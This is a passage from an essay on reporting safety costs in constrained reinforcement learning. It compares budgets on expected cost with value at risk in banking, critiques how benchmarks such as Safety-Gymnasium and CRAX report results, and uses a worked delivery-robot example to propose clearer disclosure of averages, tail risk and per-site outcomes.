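A safety result for an agent could lose its qualification in much the same way. For example, a paper might report an expected cost of 10 for a delivery robot against a budget of 25. A consultant might then write that the robot "satisfies its safety constraint", and a city official might receive a form with the box marked "safe" ticked. Each statement is accurate by the terms of the document before it, but the official cannot tell from the form that some trips may go far over the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines safety explicitly, but the full definition, with the remark that single episodes may exceed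 the budget, is in an appendix. Someone who has read only the title would see the word "safe" without that definition.

### Value at risk in banking

Banks have had a longer and costlier experience with a similar number, value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small fraction of days. VaR spread through the industry after J. P. Morgan published its method in 1994. In an example from The Baseline Scenario's *The Economics of Models* (2009), a bank with a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million will lose less than $10 million on 99% of days. On the other two or three of the year's roughly 250 trading days, it will lose at least that much, and possibly far more.

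Supporters of VaR argued that it summarised the risks of very different trading desks in one number. The economist Philippe Jorion argued in 1997 that the main benefit came from computing it, because a bank had to find out what it was exposed to. Neither argument requires VaR to be the largest possible loss.

After the 2008 crash, even professional risk modellers criticised risk modelling. In The New York Times (2009), Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, said it had not helped as much as it should have, and the consultant Marc Groz called value at risk (VaR) a very limited tool. The fund manager David Einhorn had compared VaR to an air bag that fails only in an accident, and thought it potentially catastrophic when it "creates a false sense of security among senior managers and watchdogs".

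In September 2009, a US House subcommittee held a hearing on VaR. According to the House Science Committee's *Subcommittee Examines the Role of Risk Modeling* (2009), VaR was widely viewed as a key factor in the extreme risk-taking that led to the financial crisis. The witnesses included Nassim Taleb, who had attacked VaR for years, and Gregg Berman, whose company developed VaR models for customers. The Baseline Scenario described their agreement about VaR's problems as surprising.

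Einhorn's criticism of VaR is the closest parallel to false assurance from a cost budget, because he was worried about executives and regulators who relied on the number without working with it. However, this is an informed opinion, and he does not identify a bank whose managers mistook VaR for a maximum loss. Banks can also take too much risk for reasons other than misreading a statistic, such as bonuses that reward this year's profit.

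The regulators' response gives firmer evidence, but of a different problem. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, first proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). A second round of proposals under the same title (2013) set out the details and the reasons. VaR had failed to capture "tail risk", the size of losses beyond the threshold, and the rules based on it had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

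The second reason applies even when everyone reads VaR correctly. Suppose a trading desk has a strategy that makes a small profit on most days but loses $1 billion on 0.8% of days, about two a year. Because these days make up less than 1% of the total, the desk's 1% VaR shows no loss. A trader who understands VaR would see the appeal of a strategy that earns money without using any of the desk's VaR limit. The courier robot exploits a chance constraint in the same way.

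Expected shortfall does capture the risk of this strategy, because the Committee chose to average the worst 2.5% of losses. Ignoring the small profits, the desk's expected shortfall is 0.008 × $1 billion / 0.025 = $320 million. The Committee expected the new measure to capture about as much risk as the old 1% VaR. It does if losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, since the 1% VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations and the 2.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The two measures diverge when large losses are concentrated in a few days.

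The Committee also saw problems that a change of formula could not fix. Banks had calibrated their models to recent, calm markets, so they entered the crisis with too little capital. The rules had also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge its positions within ten days, which proved false when markets became illiquid. The new proposals required banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe financial stress, and to assume that some positions would take up to a year to sell or hedge. They kept VaR for checking banks' models against their actual losses.

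### Do specialists need the warning?

A researcher might reply that nobody in the field is misled, because papers on safe reinforcement learning define the constraint in a formula, and anyone who can read E[C] ≤ d knows that it limits an average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, is good evidence for this. It states that "an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories".

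Some researchers also report the measures separately, so they evidently know the difference and expect their readers to care about it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the mean cost, the violation rate and the "excess cost", which is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget, counting episodes within the budget as zero. In one environment, a method with an adaptive penalty had a lower mean cost than the method it was compared with (4.08 against 5.55) but a slightly higher excess cost (2.23 against 2.17). A reader's ranking of the two methods would therefore depend on which measure they saw.

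But specialists can be careless with their own terms. Robert Mureau of the Royal Dutch Meteorological Institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the institute sometimes asked people, including meteorologists, what its forecasts meant, and found striking confusion about probabilities. The institute's website had added to the confusion by explaining a 10–30% chance of rain as rain "almost nowhere" and a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which suggests that the percentage refers to area. In *Report on The Risks of Financial Modeling, VaR and the Economic Breakdown*, his written testimony to the House hearing, Taleb (2009) introduced VaR as a projection of "the expected extreme loss" at a given level of confidence. Taken literally, that phrase is closer to a description of expected shortfall, the measure that later replaced VaR. Taleb certainly knew the difference, but a member of Congress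 could not have learned it from his description.

The objection also assumes that only specialists use the results. If governments base safety standards on such measures, as OpenAI hoped, most of the people who write or enforce those standards will not have read the formula. In banking, experts knew VaR's limits, but Einhorn still saw a false sense of security among senior managers and regulators. The objection is therefore convincing for the researchers who write and review the papers, but much less so for an official who has to approve a robot.

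It is an open question whether such an official would misread a cost budget, and an experiment like that of Grounds and colleagues could help answer it. Researchers could tell one group of officials that a robot "stays within its safety budget of 25 per trip" and another that its average cost per trip is at most 25, then ask both groups how many trips in 100 might cost more than 25. If many more people in the first group answered "none", the word "budget" would be misleading people. If most people in both groups answered "none", changing the wording alone would not be enough to prevent the misreading.

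## How to report cost so that it is not taken for a guarantee

Careful wording prevents some misreadings, but a writer can only describe what someone has measured. If she knows only that a robot's average cost is 11, she can't tell a city official how many trips went over a budget of 25. According to Tetteh and Fleming, standard evaluations in safe reinforcement learning report the mean cost but not how costs are distributed across episodes.

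### What benchmarks publish now

*Safety-Gymnasium* comes with 16 algorithms, and its results tables give one reward figure and one cost figure for each algorithm on each task. The cost is an average from ten evaluation iterations with several training runs. Black print marks "compliance" with the limit of 25 and grey print marks a "breach", so both words refer to the average. The tables don't include the spread, the share of episodes over the limit or the highest cost. Ten iterations may also be too few to catch bad episodes. If each iteration is one episode and one episode in ten goes badly, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is bad.

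The accompanying text says that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, where a simulated body has to run without speeding. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this is true only of the average over all six tasks, which is 24.4. On the humanoid task, its mean cost was 59.85, more than twice the limit.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster. They tested seven safe methods and one unconstrained method on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each. They call a policy safe when its mean cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, although they state in an appendix that the reported costs come from training episodes. The 95% confidence intervals in their charts show how much the average differs between training runs, not how much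 the cost differs between episodes.

The "Safe%" column in their summary table gives the percentage of the eight tasks on which the mean cost was below 25, though a newcomer would probably read it as the percentage of safe episodes. PPO-Lagrangian scores 100% at the two harder levels. One task at the hardest level is to push a block to a moving target, and its mean cost there was 24.9. With that mean, nearly a quarter of episodes could have cost 100 or more. On another task at that level, where a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, the policy counted as safe with a reward of 0.0.

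Counting passes also hides how far a method exceeds the limit when it fails. At the middle level, PPOPID, a refined Lagrangian method, was safe on 50% of tasks, and PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward, was safe on 38%. Their pass rates look similar, but PPOPID never exceeded the limit by more than 1.5, while PPOCost exceeded it by as much as 308.

Tomilin and colleagues also measure violations during training. At each evaluation they subtract the budget from the average cost and count only a positive remainder. They say a result of zero "means the method never exceeded the cost budget", but because they take the average first, many episodes may have exceeded the budget even if the average did not. They acknowledge that they evaluate safety only through constraints on expected cost. However, they offer an adjustable budget to support fields such as nuclear reactor control, which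 they say tolerates no margin for error. Lowering the budget on the average would not meet that requirement unless the budget was zero.

The results in these two benchmarks cannot support any of the three stronger promises, because the tables don't include figures for single episodes, a separate rate for serious events or a breakdown by starting state. CRAX's formal definition requires the expected cost to stay within the budget from every starting state, but the published averages don't show whether this holds.

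In their experiments with an emergency stop, Wachi and colleagues plotted the highest episode cost alongside the average, with a limit of 20. They argue that meeting a constraint "on average" is not enough for a Mars rover, where a single violation could end the mission. The highest costs showed that Sauté RL went over the limit in some episodes and their own method did not, although both methods aim to limit every episode. But when they write that their method satisfies the constraint in "the worst-case", they mean the worst case they observed in five training runs.

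Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) take a different precaution in *GUARD*, another benchmark. In describing the methods they include, they state that three of them, including TRPO-Lagrangian, have no theoretical guarantee of satisfying the constraint. This takes one sentence per method and appears where a reader is most likely to assume there is a guarantee. Their description of Constrained Policy Optimization is easier to misread, because they credit it with a "worst-case cost violation guarantee". The constraint applies to expected cost, so the guarantee limits how far the *average* cost can exceed the limit after an update, not the cost of the worst episode.

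The number after a ± sign can mean different things. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, lists a cost of 22.90 ± 16.85 in a results table. If a number like 16.85 is the standard deviation across episodes, it describes how much the cost varies from one episode to the next. If it is the standard deviation across training runs, some trained policies have a much higher average cost than others. If it is a standard error, the average itself is very uncertain. A table should therefore state next to the numbers which of these it gives.

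### One test, two summaries

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a delivery robot on 1,000 trips, 50 at each of 20 sites, with a budget of d = 25. Of these trips, 940 cost 0, 50 cost 20 and ten cost 1,000. The mean is

(940 × 0 + 50 × 20 + 10 × 1,000) / 1,000 = 11.

The developer could publish this summary:

> The robot operated well within its safety budget. Its average cost was 11 against a limit of 25, and its 95th-percentile cost was 20.

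Both results are correct, but the 95th percentile misses the bad trips because they make up only 1% of the total, though readers may assume it covers them. The 99th percentile misses them too, because only ten trips in 1,000 cost more than 20. A reader would have no reason to suspect that some trips cost 40 times the budget.

The same test contains answers to most questions a reader might have. Suppose also that there were no injuries, that all ten costly trips were at one site by the harbour, and that the other 40 trips there had zero cost.

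| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What will trips cost on average in the long run? | Mean, with a 95% interval | 11 (about 6 to 19) |
| How often does a single trip go over the budget? | Share of trips over the budget, with a 95% interval | 1% (about 0.5% to 1.8%) |
| How bad are the bad trips? | CVaR at α = 0.1 | 110 |
| What was the highest cost in the test? | Maximum, with the number of trips | 1,000, in 1,000 trips |
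| How likely is an injury? | Rate of injuries, with an upper 95% limit | None in 1,000 trips (up to about 0.3%) |
| What about the people at one site? | Mean at each site | 200 at the harbour, about 1 elsewhere |

The usual interval for the mean, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is about 5 to 17, but it is unreliable here because ten trips account for 10,000 of the total cost of 11,000. It is better to start from the number of costly trips. Ten in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If each costly trip costs 1,000 and the small costs stay as they are, the mean lies between about 6 and 19. This whole interval is below the average budget of 25, so the developer has fairly good evidence that the robot meets it.

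This interval describes one trained policy. To make a claim about the training *method*, the developer has to train several policies and calculate an interval across them, as Tomilin and colleagues do. Their interval extended on average about 40% either side of the mean with three training runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 runs, because the first three happened to give similar results. A city buying one robot with fixed software mostly needs the interval across trips, while a researcher choosing a method needs the one across runs.

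CVaR here is the average cost of the costliest tenth of trips. These are the ten that cost 1,000, the 50 that cost 20 and 40 that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 11,000 / 100 = 110. Software can easily get this wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sensibly advises researchers to report tail measures if the real system fails in the tail. It defines CVaR as the average of all values at or above a chosen percentile. This works for its main example, response times, because two response times are hardly ever exactly equal. But the 90th percentile of the robot's costs is 0, and every trip costs at least 0, so the formula would average all 1,000 trips and give 11 instead of 110. Sorting the trips by cost and averaging the 100 costliest avoids the error.

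A reader can check a published CVaR against the mean. The two are equal only if every episode has the same cost, so a CVaR of 11 is suspicious here. When costs cannot be negative, CVaR at α = 0.1 cannot exceed ten times the mean. Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of 10.2 for one result, which exceeds this limit only because they divided a CVaR of 204 by a mean rounded to 20.

The textbook's other two measures, "violation rate" and "maximum violation", apply to steps, although a reader could easily think they apply to episodes. If each step costs 0 or 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, a mean episode cost of 11 is the same as a violation rate of 1.1%, so the rate adds no information about how the violations are spread over episodes. The maximum violation is even less informative, because it is 1 whether an episode has one violation or a thousand.

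### The highest cost and the harbour

The highest cost in a test does not bound the cost of later trips. If the developer ran another 1,000 trips under the same conditions, the chance that at least one had a higher cost than any in the first test could be as high as one half, because the highest-cost trip of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either group. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of trips could have a cost above 1,000 even if none in the test did.

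The maximum also depends on the number of trips in the test. A developer who tested the same robot on only 100 trips would have a 37% chance of seeing no trip that cost 1,000, and would then report a maximum of at most 20. If readers compared the two maximums without knowing the number of trips, the less thorough test would make the robot look safer.

The results by site matter most, because the overall mean of 11 describes neither the harbour nor the other sites. Ten of the harbour's 50 trips cost 1,000 each, so its mean is at least 10 × 1,000 / 50 = 200, which is eight times the budget. One in five harbour trips goes over the budget, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. The mean across the other 19 sites is about 1.

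Although none of the 50 trips at each of the other sites went over the budget, the true rate of over-budget trips at any one site could still be up to about 6%. The developer can say that she found no problem at those sites and, with confidence, that the harbour is different, but she can't say that any particular site is safe. A problem that affects wheelchair users at every site would also not show up in a table that divides the trips only by site.

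A cost report also needs to include how well the robot did its task, because a robot that never leaves the mail room delivers nothing but usually incurs no cost. Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting the tail together with how often episodes are safe and how much reward the safe ones earn. For the delivery robot, that reward could be the number of parcels delivered on trips within the budget.

### Wording that states what the number covers

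With these results, the developer could write a better summary:

> In 1,000 test trips at 20 sites, the robot's average cost was 11 per trip (95% interval: about 6 to 19). The budget of 25 applies to this average, not to each trip. Ten trips went over 25, and each of those cost 1,000. All ten were at the harbour site, where the average over 50 trips was 200. There were no injuries, but 1,000 trips are too few to rule out an injury rate as high as 3 in 1,000. The test ran in dry weather with the current software, and results may differ in other conditions.

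A general version could read:

> The average cost per episode was [mean] ([interval]) over [number] episodes at [places, or with a set of prompts], with [software version and conditions]. The budget of [d] applies to this average and does not limit the cost of any one episode, the chance of [a named catastrophe] or the risk to any one person. [Number] of the episodes went over [d], and the highest cost was [maximum].

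The second sentence matters most, because "the budget applies to this average" specifies what the budget limits, while "stayed within its budget" does not. The list of what the budget does not limit should stay next to the result, because the next person who summarises the result will probably leave the list out if it is in an appendix.

The general version gives the results as counts of episodes because readers can understand a percentage and still be wrong about what it is a percentage *of*, as with the rain forecasts. "A 1% violation rate" could refer to trips, steps or people, while "ten of the 1,000 trips" makes clear that the developer counted trips. It is also better than "one trip in every hundred", which an operator could take to mean that a bad trip is due after 99 good ones. The phrase "10-year flood" can mislead in the same way.

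The interval keeps the average of 11 from looking more certain than it is. Reporting an interval, or admitting that the test was too short to rule out injuries, may make readers trust the developer less. But a reader who trusted the robot because she thought no trip could cost more than 25 is better off trusting it less, and the developer would lose that trust anyway after the first trip that cost 1,000.

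The test conditions matter because an algorithm's name does not identify a particular trained policy. On the navigation task PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 22.87 in Safety-Gymnasium's tables and 47 in Tetteh and Fleming's test. The claim "TRPO-Lagrangian meets the budget on PointGoal1" is therefore true only of the policies in Safety-Gymnasium's tables.

The measured cost also depends on the choice of test episodes. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the random seed of each test episode, so that others can repeat the test and different policies face the same 100 layouts. This makes comparisons fairer, but no policy is tested on a dangerous layout that is missing from the 100.

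For a language model, the summary should describe the prompts and how the developer obtained them, because ordinary questions and attempts to elicit harmful answers produce very different averages. It should also name the judge. "The cost model scored 97% of answers as safe" is more accurate than "97% of answers were safe", because cost models and other judges have often disagreed. Since scores below zero can offset harmful answers in the mean, the summary should give the share of answers over the limit first.

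### Objections to reporting more

The sound summary is about four times as long as the misleading one and may well confuse a busy official, which is a fair reason not to give every reader every measure. The official who has to approve the robot needs to know how many trips went over the budget, what happened on them and where they took place. She can do without the 95th percentile and probably CVaR. The developer can put the remaining measures in a table for specialists, provided that the short version doesn't claim more than the table supports.

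Researchers have limited space for reporting cost. Tomilin and colleagues present results for eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels, or 192 combinations. Adding five measures to each would make the tables unreadable, but there is room for one more column, with either CVaR or the share of episodes over the budget. The researchers could also publish the cost of every test episode. With ten training runs per combination and 128 episodes per run, that comes to 245,760 numbers, which would fit in a small file and let anyone calculate the measure they need.

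CVaR is hard to explain, but the writer can leave out the name and say that "the costliest tenth of trips had an average cost of 110". This number still has a drawback for lay readers, because no trip cost close to 110. It averages ten terrible trips with 90 others that were harmless or nearly so. CVaR also depends heavily on the fraction chosen. It is 216 for the worst twentieth of trips and 1,000 for the worst hundredth. For most readers, "ten trips cost 1,000 each" is clearer and more informative. CVaR is more useful to a designer who wants to set a limit or compare two policies whose costs vary smoothly.

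Tail estimates are worth publishing even though they often rest on a handful of episodes and are therefore noisy. In the robot's test, the mean is just as noisy as CVaR, since more than 90% of it comes from the same ten trips. Leaving out CVaR would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. A noisy estimate can also be good enough to show that CVaR is far above 25. If the true rate of costly trips is between 0.5% and 1.8%, CVaR is roughly between 60 and 190.

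In simulation, the developer can often run more episodes. CRAX simulates about a million steps per second on its basic navigation task, where an episode has 1,000 steps, so 100,000 episodes take under two minutes, apart from the time the policy needs to choose its actions. If 1% of those episodes were costly, the 95% interval for that rate would narrow to between 0.94% and 1.06%. Safety-Gymnasium reached between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second in the same comparison, so the same test would take about one and a half to nine hours, which is still practical for the final policy in a paper. The developer has no such shortcut for physical robots or for dangers that the simulator doesn't model, and has to publish a wide interval or admit that the test is inconclusive.

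The objection that such figures cause alarm is harder to answer. A cost of 1,000 against a budget of 25 sounds alarming, and an official who focuses on it may reject a robot that is safer than the delivery vans it would replace. People would then suffer more harm because of a number meant to protect them. Tomilin and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars, where perfect safety is sometimes impossible because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are limited. Proper testing will reveal some bad trips, so a reader who expects none will reject every system that has been properly tested.

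The developer can reduce this risk without hiding the bad trips. She can give the maximum after the number of trips, as in the summary above, and explain what a cost of 1,000 means, because the official may accept a loading bay blocked for an hour but probably not a blocked fire exit. It would help most to add the same measures for the alternative, such as the vans' costs on the same routes. If the vans also have one bad trip in a hundred, the robot's record is no reason to reject it, though the official may still have reason to keep it away from the harbour. An official who is alarmed by an accurate number can ask about it, but she would have no reason to ask if the number were missing.

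### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this disclosure for systems it classes as high-risk, though these duties do not apply yet. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. Article 13 requires them to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is intended to be used on.

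Neither article specifies whether a provider should publish a mean, a share of episodes or a tail measure, and it is debatable whether a safety cost counts as an accuracy metric. A provider could perhaps declare an average cost of 11 and consider the duty to report accuracy fulfilled. The duty to describe foreseeable risks is harder to satisfy with an average. If the delivery robot were a high-risk system and its costly trips endangered people, a provider who knew about the harbour would almost certainly have to mention it in the instructions.
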